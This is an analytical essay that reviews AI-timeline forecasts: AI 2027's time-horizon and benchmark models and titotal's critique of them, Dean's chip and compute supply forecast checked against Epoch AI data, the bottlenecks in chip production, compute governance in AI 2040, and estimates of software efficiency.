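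Both stories are plausible, but neither side had a measurement to support its version. Lifland tried to put numbers on his intuition without first checking what they implied for the model. He got an α of about 7% by comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks, and about 30% by comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years. His estimates imply that the original curve speeds up too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He expected the effect to become substantial somewhere between weeks and months.

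The result depends heavily on the horizon at which acceleration starts. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months until the horizon reaches a 40-hour week, and then shrinks by 10% per doubling, the curve takes about 44 months to reach Jurkovic's threshold and 60 to reach Lifland's, compared with 29 and 37 months for the original curve. The assumed acceleration at short horizons therefore accounts for most of the time the original curve saves, but the argument from skills is weakest at those horizons.

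The authors also argue that the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if an AI is ever able to do everything expert humans can do at a given success rate. According to METR's own paper, such an AI would have an infinite horizon at that rate. titotal found this hard to accept, because an infinite horizon sounds like the ability to finish a task that would take a person forever. The original supplement also expressed doubt, noting that the horizon stays finite if an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer.

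They later became more confident. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the disagreement to two ideas of what a horizon measures. If it measures a task's inherent difficulty, some tasks will always be too hard. If it measures how long tasks take people, an AI only needs to match people on every task they can do to have an infinite horizon, and it can use more time and computation on longer tasks. Its success rate might even rise with task length, since luck matters less over a long project. The rate might instead fall but level off above 80%, which would still make the 80% horizon infinite. The AI Futures Project thinks it less likely that the rate eventually drops below 80%, which would make the horizon finite but enormous.

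Even if they are right, the argument applies to AI far beyond the superhuman coder. They concede that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, though they think a sudden change is unlikely. A forecast that stops at 1.5 months or 10 years depends on how growth behaves before that point.

titotal later raised another difficulty with the steep part of the curve. At the central values, the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Companies could not add many chips, collect much new data or hire many researchers in that time, and the model accounts for research done by AI elsewhere. It is hard to see what would cause the improvement. But this stretch comes after both forecasters' thresholds, so a different curve there would leave their dates unchanged.

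### Two curves through the same points

titotal also showed how little METR's data could do to settle the matter. The graph had 11 points. titotal fitted the superexponential equation to them and got a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%. Then titotal fitted a different curve with three adjustable numbers, called "quadexp", on which growth also keeps speeding up but the horizon never becomes infinite. The two curves were almost indistinguishable over the years METR had measured. By 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

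METR had fitted only a plain exponential, and titotal thought that was the right choice. A curve with more adjustable parameters can fit the past more closely without predicting the future any better. titotal estimated that the full *AI 2027* curve, with research speed-ups and the other adjustments, has nine parameters.

To make the range visible, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which points to trust.

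| What the curve assumes | Date for 1.5 months of work | Date for 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace, with each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve with research speed-ups, using Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The 2024–2025 pace continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
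| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal did not consider the six equally likely and endorsed none of them. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have fitted well on the group's own blog. What they disagree about is what to do next. titotal declined to offer a replacement, since it would also be shaky. The authors think a forecaster should weigh the curves by how plausible their causes are.

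Their position is reasonable, but if the weights come mostly from judgment about causes, a curve's good fit to past data adds little support. The team accepts this, and says that apparent acceleration in the data is weak evidence for their view and that the data are equally weak evidence against it. The original superexponential curve, with speed-ups included, fitted the past badly. It fitted much better after the team corrected an error in the speed-up formula, but they attributed much of the improvement to luck, because they had never checked the fit before publishing.

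### The graph people saw

Most readers never saw the model's real curves. A side note in *AI 2027* showed a smooth line through METR's data towards a superhuman coder in March 2027, and Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it online. When OpenAI released new models whose horizons fell near the line, Alexander cited them as support for one of the scenario's predictions. Kokotajlo said they were consistent with the prediction, but that it was much too early to tell.

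titotal discovered that the line did not come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The first version put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out the two oldest AI systems, whose points made the fit look worse. Lifland confirmed that the line was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. He then compared it with simulated runs that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it was not representative.

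The team later found that the line did not match its caption either. A coding error applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon instead of each doubling of the horizon. The team apologised and published a corrected graph with real runs from the model. They said they should have used real runs from the start or labelled the line more clearly, and that Lifland had planned to replace the line but ran out of time.

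The AI Futures Project still thought titotal exaggerated the damage. The published line was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new AI systems that landed on the line were ahead of the model. Comparing them with the model would have made short timelines look more likely. This is a fair point about the direction of the error, but the comparison mostly tests how fast the horizon is doubling, as the AI Futures Project says, and is little evidence of whether the doublings are getting shorter. Readers who saw a few points on the curve could easily have thought that the data supported its shape.

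### The benchmark fit that the code never used

When critics attacked the time-horizon model, its authors often pointed to their benchmarks-and-gaps model, which starts from RE-Bench and which Lifland trusted more. They defined mastery of RE-Bench as an average score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human could achieve with eight hours per task. The typical person they had data for scored 0.66 in that time, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6.

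To estimate the date of mastery, the supplement fits a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling, to the record scores over time. It sets the ceiling at about 2.0 by judgment, and the fitted curve reaches 1.5 in 2026. It reports that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moves the date by only about half a year. titotal objected that all the ceilings tested were well above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve showed AI already almost at its maximum.

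Lifland had a good reason to reject that last result, because people had already beaten its ceiling with solutions scoring 1.0. But this means the ceiling could not come from the data, so the authors had to assume one of about 2.0. The fit shows when AI would reach 1.5 if that assumption is correct.

titotal then looked for the fit in the program and found that it wasn't there. The program draws the date of mastery from a range that each forecaster typed in. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal called the omission of these dates from the write-up a clear falsehood, but this was wrong. The supplement did list them, in a table in its RE-Bench section. titotal corrected the critique and apologised, while maintaining that the text still gave the impression that the program used the fitted curve.

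The authors replied that the ranges differed visibly from the fit and from each other, which could not have happened if the program had used the fit directly. They added a sentence that said the fit had informed their dates without fully determining them. Their written explanation is that the fit probably overestimated the pace of progress slightly, because no new record had appeared in early 2025. This still seems inconsistent with the numbers, because slower progress is a reason for later dates, and titotal found that the most likely date in both forecasters' distributions was about half a year earlier than in the fit.

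From the date of mastery, the program extends the time horizon again. In Lifland's version, it raises the horizon from roughly 2.5 hours to about 90 hours, then adds months for the remaining gaps. The increase in the horizon is only about five doublings. At the central doubling time of three months, the constant curve covers it in 15 months and the 10% curve in 12. The shape of the curve therefore matters much less here, as the authors said when defending the model.

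Part of the reason, however, is that the authors had already built some acceleration into both curves. They cut the doubling time from 4.5 months to 3, partly to allow for superexponential growth before RE-Bench was mastered, and applied the cut even to runs that were supposed to be exponential. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve would need about 23 months. titotal noticed this, and the authors agreed that their method was not ideal but thought it made little difference to the final date. They also accepted that the RE-Bench stage had no real purpose. They had kept it from a version that predated METR's time-horizon paper, partly because they were short of time, and they dropped it from the model that replaced this one in December 2025.

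### How far the revisions moved the date

In his May 2025 revision, Lifland treated α as uncertain and let the acceleration begin later in some runs. Only a quarter of runs now started out superexponential, but about 90% eventually became so. titotal could not see why growth should stay exponential for a while and then become superexponential. Lifland answered that the argument from skills gets stronger as tasks get longer, which is at least consistent with his own estimates of α.

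The revision moved the median of the time-horizon model from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps model from December 2028 to March 2030. Lifland credited another critic, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring all the changes.

According to the AI Futures Project's breakdown, letting the acceleration begin later added about five months to the time-horizon model's median, and making α uncertain added one. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which added 13 months. Later, fixing the error in the speed-up formula and making other small corrections brought the median to November 2029. Across all these changes, the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

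These corrections did not settle whether growth is superexponential. By late 2025 the authors thought they should have given that possibility more than a 45% chance, even though their overall dates had moved later. Lifland estimated that someone who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. On his numbers, the shape of the curve strongly affects the chance of an early arrival.

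### What METR's newer measurements can decide

New data are more useful for correcting the doubling time than for determining the shape of the curve. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Growth has clearly been faster in recent years, but either a gradual acceleration or a single switch to a faster constant rate in 2024 would produce that result.

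The original model's two main curves also stay close together for a long time. Twelve months after the start, the constant curve gives an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes and the superexponential curve about 115, a gap of around 20%. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and the correction alone lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

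By the time the curves separate, METR's tasks are too short to measure the difference. METR considers 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The forecast uses 80% horizons, which METR's first report found were about a fifth as long, so the equivalent limit is a little over three hours. The constant curve reaches that limit after about 17 months and the superexponential curve after about 14. A year later the curves would be far apart, but METR would need much longer tasks to tell which was right. In May 2026 it listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A minimum like that shows that the horizon has grown a great deal, but not whether the latest doubling was shorter than the one before.

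Single results are even less useful. When the AI Futures Project checked its model against GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, it got a doubling time of about 7 months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 4 months counting from the start of its own simulations on 1 April. The second figure is wrong because the project counted 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August instead of about 4.2. The corrected doubling time is 5.3 months. Moving the starting date by five weeks therefore changes whether GPT-5 appears to fit the old trend or something close to the new one.

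Longer tasks would let METR see whether doublings are getting shorter, but not why. The authors claim that each doubling needs less effective compute than the last. But doublings could just as easily take less calendar time because companies are buying more chips, or because AI is speeding up research, which the model counts separately. To tell these explanations apart, a reviewer needs estimates of how much computing power went into each new system and how much the software had improved.

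## Chip output and the supply of computing power

AI companies cannot train larger models or run more experiments than their chips allow, so the dates in *AI 2027* depend partly on how many chips factories can make. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to 10 million Nvidia H100s in March 2025 and would have the equivalent of 100 million by December 2027, growing by a factor of about 2.25 a year.

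### Yearly output and the total stock

Dean estimates the annual growth in the supply of computing power by multiplying two trends. Each year, chips improve so that a given area of silicon does 1.35 times as much work, and factories make 1.65 times as much chip area. The product is 2.23, which Dean rounds to 2.25.

The 1.35 figure is a historical trend measured by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. Nvidia's standard chip in 2027 would perform about six times as many operations per second as the H100, but it would be 2.4 times as large. Performance for a given chip area would therefore grow by a factor of 2.5 in three years, or about 1.36 a year.

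| Dean's forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance for a given area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Output in the year (millions of H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year-end (millions of H100-equivalents) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power for AI data centres (gigawatts) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |
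| Spending on AI data centres | $110bn | $270bn | $400bn | $600bn | $1tn |

Because output more than doubles each year, most of the installed stock is always less than a year old. If factories made only half of the 60 million Dean expected in 2027, the stock would be 30% smaller, at 70 million instead of 100 million. If they met his forecast and output then stayed at 60 million a year, the stock would still grow to about 160 million in 2028. Computing power can therefore keep growing while chip sales are flat.

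Dean's forecast is mostly independent of the rest of *AI 2027*, but it does include some effect from AI on chip design. On the historical trend, chips made in 2027 would be 2.2 times as good as the H100. Dean raised this to 2.4, mainly because AI would help companies design specialised chips. The increase adds about 5 million H100-equivalents to that year's output. An AI-designed chip adds no computing power until a factory can mass-produce it. Negele argues in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* that how quickly designs reach mass production determines how strongly computing power can feed back into making more computing power.

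### What one company gets and how it uses it

The scenario requires one company to have a lot of chips, regardless of how many the rest of the world has. Dean used OpenAI as a stand-in for the leading company and projected that its share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. Because the world's total would also grow about tenfold, the company would have 40 times as much computing power, which means growth of 3.4 times a year. Dean expected the company to pay for this with revenue, which would rise from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027.

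The next table multiplies Dean's percentages by the company's average computing power, which is 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 15 million in the last quarter of 2027.

| Use | Share, 2024 | Share, late 2027 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% | 50,000 | 3.3 million |
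| Research experiments | 4% | 35% | 10,000 | 5.3 million |
| Running AI research agents | 1% | 6% | 2,500 | 900,000 |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% | 82,500 | 2 million |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% | 5,000 | 600,000 |

Computing power grows about 500-fold for experiments and 30-fold for training. Dean reasons that once AI agents do the research, labour becomes plentiful and experiments scarce. Running more agents would take chips away from the experiments they need, so the agents' share of computing power stays at 6%.

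That share is still enough to run many copies of a model, and a company can run fewer copies to make each one faster. With 1,000 of the specialised chips that Dean imagined for 2027, it could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Dean chose a balance between number and speed, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year.

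Dean called the split of computing power between uses "a best guess not an informed forecast", but considered the estimates of chip production and companies' shares better informed. A reviewer could therefore accept the estimate of 100 million chips but reject the 35% share for experiments.

### How a shortfall becomes a delay

Suppose the world has fewer chips than Dean forecast. If the stock multiplies by g each year, it multiplies by g^t in t years. To make up a shortfall by a factor s, it has to grow until g^t = s, so the delay in years is:

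delay = ln(s) / ln(g)

If the stock is half the forecast size, s is 2. With the stock growing 2.25 times a year, the delay is 0.693 / 0.811 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. If the stock is a tenth of the forecast size, the delay is 34 months. The formula also works for one company. If the world's stock grew as forecast but the leading company's share stayed at 5%, the company would have a quarter of the chips it needed. With the company's own stock growing 3.4 times a year, the delay would be about 14 months.

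The rule assumes that growth then resumes at the old rate. That is reasonable after a single setback, such as a factory opening late, but wrong for a lasting slowdown. Dean expected a lasting slowdown after 2027, when a shortage of factory capacity would limit growth in chip area to a factor of about 1.25 a year. With chips still improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, output would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and halving the stock would eventually cause a delay of 16 months instead of 10.

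If that slower growth had begun at the end of 2025, the stock would reach 100 million about 13 months late and a billion about 31 months late, and the delay would keep increasing as long as growth stayed slow. The formula gives only the delay in chips. AI itself could be delayed less, because better software could make up part of the shortfall.

### What the counts show

Dean forecast a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. Companies need time to install chips, so about 16 million were working if the lag was three months, and about 12 million if it was six. By the delay formula, the forecast was off by less than two months if the right figure is 20 or 16 million, and was six months too early if it is 12 million.

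In Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate. An error of that size in the world total would equal six months of growth in computing power.

The forecast was also partly lucky, because two errors largely cancelled. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million at the end of 2024. Dean started too high, at 8.5 million, but expected the stock to grow only 2.1 times in 2025.

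Some of this difference probably arises because Epoch AI and Dean counted different chips. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other chipmakers, while Dean added about 2 million H100-equivalents for chips made before 2023. Leaving out older chips makes growth look faster, which may inflate the estimate in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Output in a single year is a fairer comparison. Epoch AI's numbers imply production of about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, somewhat more than the 11 million in Dean's forecast.

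The stock of computing power will probably stay ahead of Dean's forecast in 2026. Epoch AI expects the largest cloud companies to increase spending by about 70% again, enough for the stock to double or triple. That would take it from 20 million to between 40 and 60 million by the end of the year, compared with the 40 million Dean forecast.

The leading company is also close to the forecast. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. *AI 2027* gave its fictional company 2.5 million in late 2025, so OpenAI is about four months behind the scenario. Counting the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which might add 25%, reduces the gap to less than two months.

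OpenAI already had 10% to 15% of the world's working chips, while Dean had put the leading company's share at about 9% for that winter. OpenAI's internal plans for 2027 call for data centres with a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, and Dean's figure for the leading company was 10 gigawatts.

A company's computing power can't grow faster than the world's for long, though. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a case where two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's stock triples. They would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry, so the formula's assumption that growth returns to its old rate would fail even without problems at chip factories.

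### Wafers, packaging and memory

Dean examined three inputs to chip production. Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories print processors. Advanced packaging joins the processors to their memory with very dense connections. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Dean predicted that packaging and memory would limit production through 2027 and that wafers would become a problem afterwards.

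The suppliers planned to expand packaging and memory capacity by about 1.6 times a year. Dean thought they would double it each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. This gives yearly growth of about 1.65 times, close to the suppliers' plans.

Dean chose the right inputs. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used nearly all the advanced packaging at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then added capacity, and memory became the scarcest input. All three large memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI says the industry expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. Enverus, an energy-analytics firm, still considers packaging the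 main near-term limit.

Dean's two growth factors also both depend on memory. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about twice as much as the H200. If memory is scarce, making better chips that each use more of it means making fewer chips. A reviewer who lowers the 1.65 for a memory shortage but doesn't change the 1.35 might miss part of the effect, because chip designers could put less memory on each chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the cost of AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

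Wafers have been less of a problem so far because AI chips use a small share of them. Dean put that share at no more than 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023 and thought it would stay below about 40% until 2027, even if AI chip production doubled every year. Four doublings from 3% give 48%, but the new capacity Dean expected would lower that to about 27%, which is still below 40%.

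Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used about 12% of the world's advanced wafer capacity in 2025. They can get more by outbidding companies that make chips for phones and laptops. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper otherwise very sceptical of short timelines, put Nvidia's share even lower and concluded that a hundredfold increase was theoretically possible. But Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years as AI chips move to TSMC's newer process.

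### Buildings, electricity, workers and money

A chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a factory started when *AI 2027* came out would add few, if any, chips by the end of 2027. The stock of chips at the end of 2027 depends mainly on factories that already existed or were under construction when the scenario came out, which makes it easier to forecast than the stock in 2031.

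The same international report concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided investment continues. It estimates that a training run in 2030 could use 100,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's, while the current trend requires only 10,000 times as much. This supports Dean less than it appears to, because the estimate concerns the largest training runs, which one company can keep scaling up by taking a bigger share of the world's chips even if total production falls short of expectations.

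Dean's forecast looks least accurate on electricity. It predicted that AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, published with a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates their capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The number of chips was close to the forecast, so most of the error must come from the power it assumed each chip would need. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents is 1.1 kilowatts each, compared with an average of 0.83 in Dean's table.

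A third estimate is also higher, at least 1.3 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the chips in Epoch AI's count need more than 10 gigawatts, and Epoch AI notes that a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it.

If Dean's figures for 2027 are too low by the same proportion, 100 million H100-equivalents will need roughly 80 to 110 gigawatts instead of 62. Dean placed about five sixths of the demand in the United States, where it would take up 5% to 7% of generating capacity rather than the roughly 3.5% Dean expected. That is still a small part of the grid, but companies need the power in particular places and soon. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly limit American construction.

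In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025) emphasise skilled labour as a limit. They find that a shortage of trained people makes it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone will provide more than 10³⁶ operations of cumulative computing capacity by 2034. They conclude that this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely, though they still consider a large expansion plausible.

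That ceiling of 10³⁶ operations is far above anything in *AI 2027*. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100 million of them running at full speed for a year would perform about 3 × 10³⁰. If the stock kept growing by a factor of 2.25 a year from the end of 2027 to the end of 2034, it would perform about 10³³ operations over those seven years, roughly a thousandth of the ceiling. The labour shortage could still slow factories down much earlier, but the ceiling itself is no reason to move Dean's dates. It matters to people who think transformative AI needs vastly more computation than Dean's forecast provides.

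Epoch AI says worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, a level Dean forecast for 2027. The stock of chips is at most about six months ahead of Dean's forecast, so computing power has probably cost more than Dean assumed.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to keep committing much larger sums while returns are so uncertain. For example, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, he met with disbelief. Investors have since been less cautious than this argument suggests, but the objection gets stronger as the sums grow. AI spending already equals about 3% of American GDP and takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies paying for it. Once the leading AI companies cannot take a larger share of the world's chips,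 quadrupling their computing power each year would require total spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had started to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

Money limits the construction of new chip factories less than time does, since a factory takes years to build even with unlimited funding. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that factories cost little compared with what customers already spend on AI hardware, and that Nvidia could afford to subsidise new ones.

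### What Europe 2031 changed

*Europe 2031* reuses the AI Futures Project's chip forecast and extends it from 2030 to 2031. It accepts the method of working from supply bottlenecks and the claim that the forecast does not depend on the rest of *AI 2027*. But it lowers the projection from 435 gigawatts of AI computing power in 2030 to about 370 gigawatts in 2031, in line with newer work by the AI Futures Project. In its forecast, yearly growth falls from a factor of 3.4 in the past to 2.2 today and 1.25 by 2031.

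These rates measure electricity, not chips, so they understate the growth in computing power. Dean assumed that chips do about 1.26 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. At that rate, 2.2 times as much power means about 2.8 times as many H100-equivalents, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for 2025. In 2031, 1.25 times as much power would mean about 1.6 times as many H100-equivalents, so computing power would still be growing quickly despite the slowdown.

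The revision also shows how far off the delay formula can be. At a growth rate of 1.25 times a year, 370 gigawatts in 2031 implies about 300 in 2030, so the old forecast of 435 was too high by a factor of about 1.46. Growing from 300 to 435 gigawatts would take less than six months at the old rate of 2.25 times a year, but about 20 months at 1.25.

The team expects slower growth mainly because of the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It expects the world to have about 700 of them by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else. The team calls half of that, 390 to 430 gigawatts, a conservative upper bound.

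Half may not be a conservative estimate of AI's share. Enverus estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of the world's EUV capacity in 2025 and will use only about 30% by 2030, with growth coming mainly from additional machines. At 30%, the machines would make chips for about 235 to 260 gigawatts over the whole period. The Europe 2031 forecast requires chips for about 340 gigawatts on top of the existing 30, which would take roughly 40% of all capacity. The result therefore depends on how much capacity AI companies can take from other buyers, and the two sources differ on this.

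The choice of unit also affects how far behind China appears in the AI race. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 11% in gigawatts but only 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work for the same electricity. Dean expected China to keep about 12% in H100-equivalents, partly by smuggling chips and using data centres abroad. If 5% is more accurate, the supply forecast was about right for the world but much too high for China.

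### Computing power in AI 2040

In *AI 2040*, governments decide what happens to the world's chips, so its supplement *Compute in Plan A* needs a different kind of review. Governments might intend for AI development to have less computing power than factories could supply. A reviewer has to ask whether governments could control the chips and what would happen if they lost control.

As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them all in data centres that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten calls the first step easy because so few companies can design AI chips. The supply data support this, since TSMC does most of the advanced packaging and three companies make the memory.

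Finding the existing chips looks harder. Epoch AI estimates that 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents were somewhere between sale and use at the end of 2025, and Dean assumed substantial smuggling into China. Governments could demand records that Epoch AI can't see, but even a small gap in those records could matter, because one million missing H100-equivalents would be more than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

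Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if chips accumulated while a deal slowed AI development, and the deal then broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Someone who thinks AI would almost certainly destroy humanity without one has little to lose by trying the plan, but someone who puts the risk at 10%, because they expect a shortage of computing power to keep takeoff slow, has much more to lose if the plan removes that shortage.

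In *AI 2040*, Larsen and colleagues rely on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips. The threat might deter cheating, but if it were carried out, the computing power left would depend on how much had accumulated. If the stock grew by only 50% a year, it would be about 58 times as large after ten years. Destroying 90% of it would still leave nearly six times as much computing power as the world had when the deal began.

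## Capability per unit of compute

Even with a perfect count of the world's chips, a forecaster needs two conversions to predict when an automated coder will arrive. The first converts physical compute into effective compute, using an estimate of how fast software is improving, and the second converts effective compute into ability. Chip counts can be compared with sales figures, but there is no such record for either conversion. A single uncertain number in the second can move a forecast by two decades.

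### From physical to effective compute

The first conversion is a multiplication:

E = C × A

C is the physical computation, A is software efficiency compared with a reference date, and E is effective compute. Growth rates multiply in the same way. If C grows by a factor of c each year and A by a factor of a, the time needed to multiply effective compute by R is:

t = ln R / ln(c × a)

Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If compute grows fourfold each year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold each year, and the milestone is 2.8 years away.

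The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimated how much less computation language models needed each year to reach the same performance. The estimate leaves out post-training, the later stage in which companies teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain at about 6 times, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

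The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave a much higher figure the same month, 16 to 60 times a year. This is the rate of catch-up progress, meaning how fast the computation needed to match an existing system falls. Catching up is easier than leading because a company that follows knows the goal is reachable and can copy published methods or train on the leader's outputs. A forecaster who applied the catch-up rate to the most advanced systems would probably get dates that are too early.

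| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to 1,000 times the effective compute, if compute grows 4 times a year | The same, if compute grows 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 times | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 6 times | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The table exaggerates how much the efficiency estimate matters, because it keeps the target at 1,000. Forecasters usually set the target by extrapolating past progress. Anyone who thinks software efficiency has been growing sixfold a year rather than threefold must also think that past gains in ability took more effective compute, and that future gains will too. If a milestone is 2.8 years away on current trends, the target is 1,000 for a forecaster who assumes threefold growth, about 7,000 for sixfold and about 4 million for 60-fold, and all three forecasters expect the milestone on the same date.

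Different estimates of software progress lead to different forecasts only if compute or software stops growing at its past rate. Suppose compute growth falls from 4 times a year to 2, while software keeps improving as before. The milestone is then delayed by 13 months if software improves 3 times a year, by 9 months if it improves 6 times, and by 5 months if it improves 60 times. The delay is shorter at higher rates because more of the past progress came from software, so slower compute growth matters less.

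### If software needs chips too

Slower compute growth may also slow software progress, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on chips. In the example, annual compute growth falls from a factor of 4 to its square root, 2, which halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency growth also falls to its square root, from 3 to about 1.7, effective compute grows by a factor of only about 3.5 a year. The milestone is then 5.6 years away, twice as far as before.

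Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this idea into a model. They assume that time horizon depends on effective training compute, and that progress in algorithms depends on the computation spent on experiments, X:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that A can grow at a steady rate only if A^β grows as fast as X^λ. In the long run, software's growth rate is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a company's compute, the result is:

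growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. As long as γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A forecaster can use this result without knowing how fast software improves, because the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth already includes the effect of software improvements.

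To check that γ is roughly constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation, and about 95% after correcting for models that were too large or too small for their training data. The slope was about 0.45, which means each doubling of the time horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

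Whitfill and his co-authors don't consider this evidence decisive, since it comes from only two model families and the line bends slightly at the top. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

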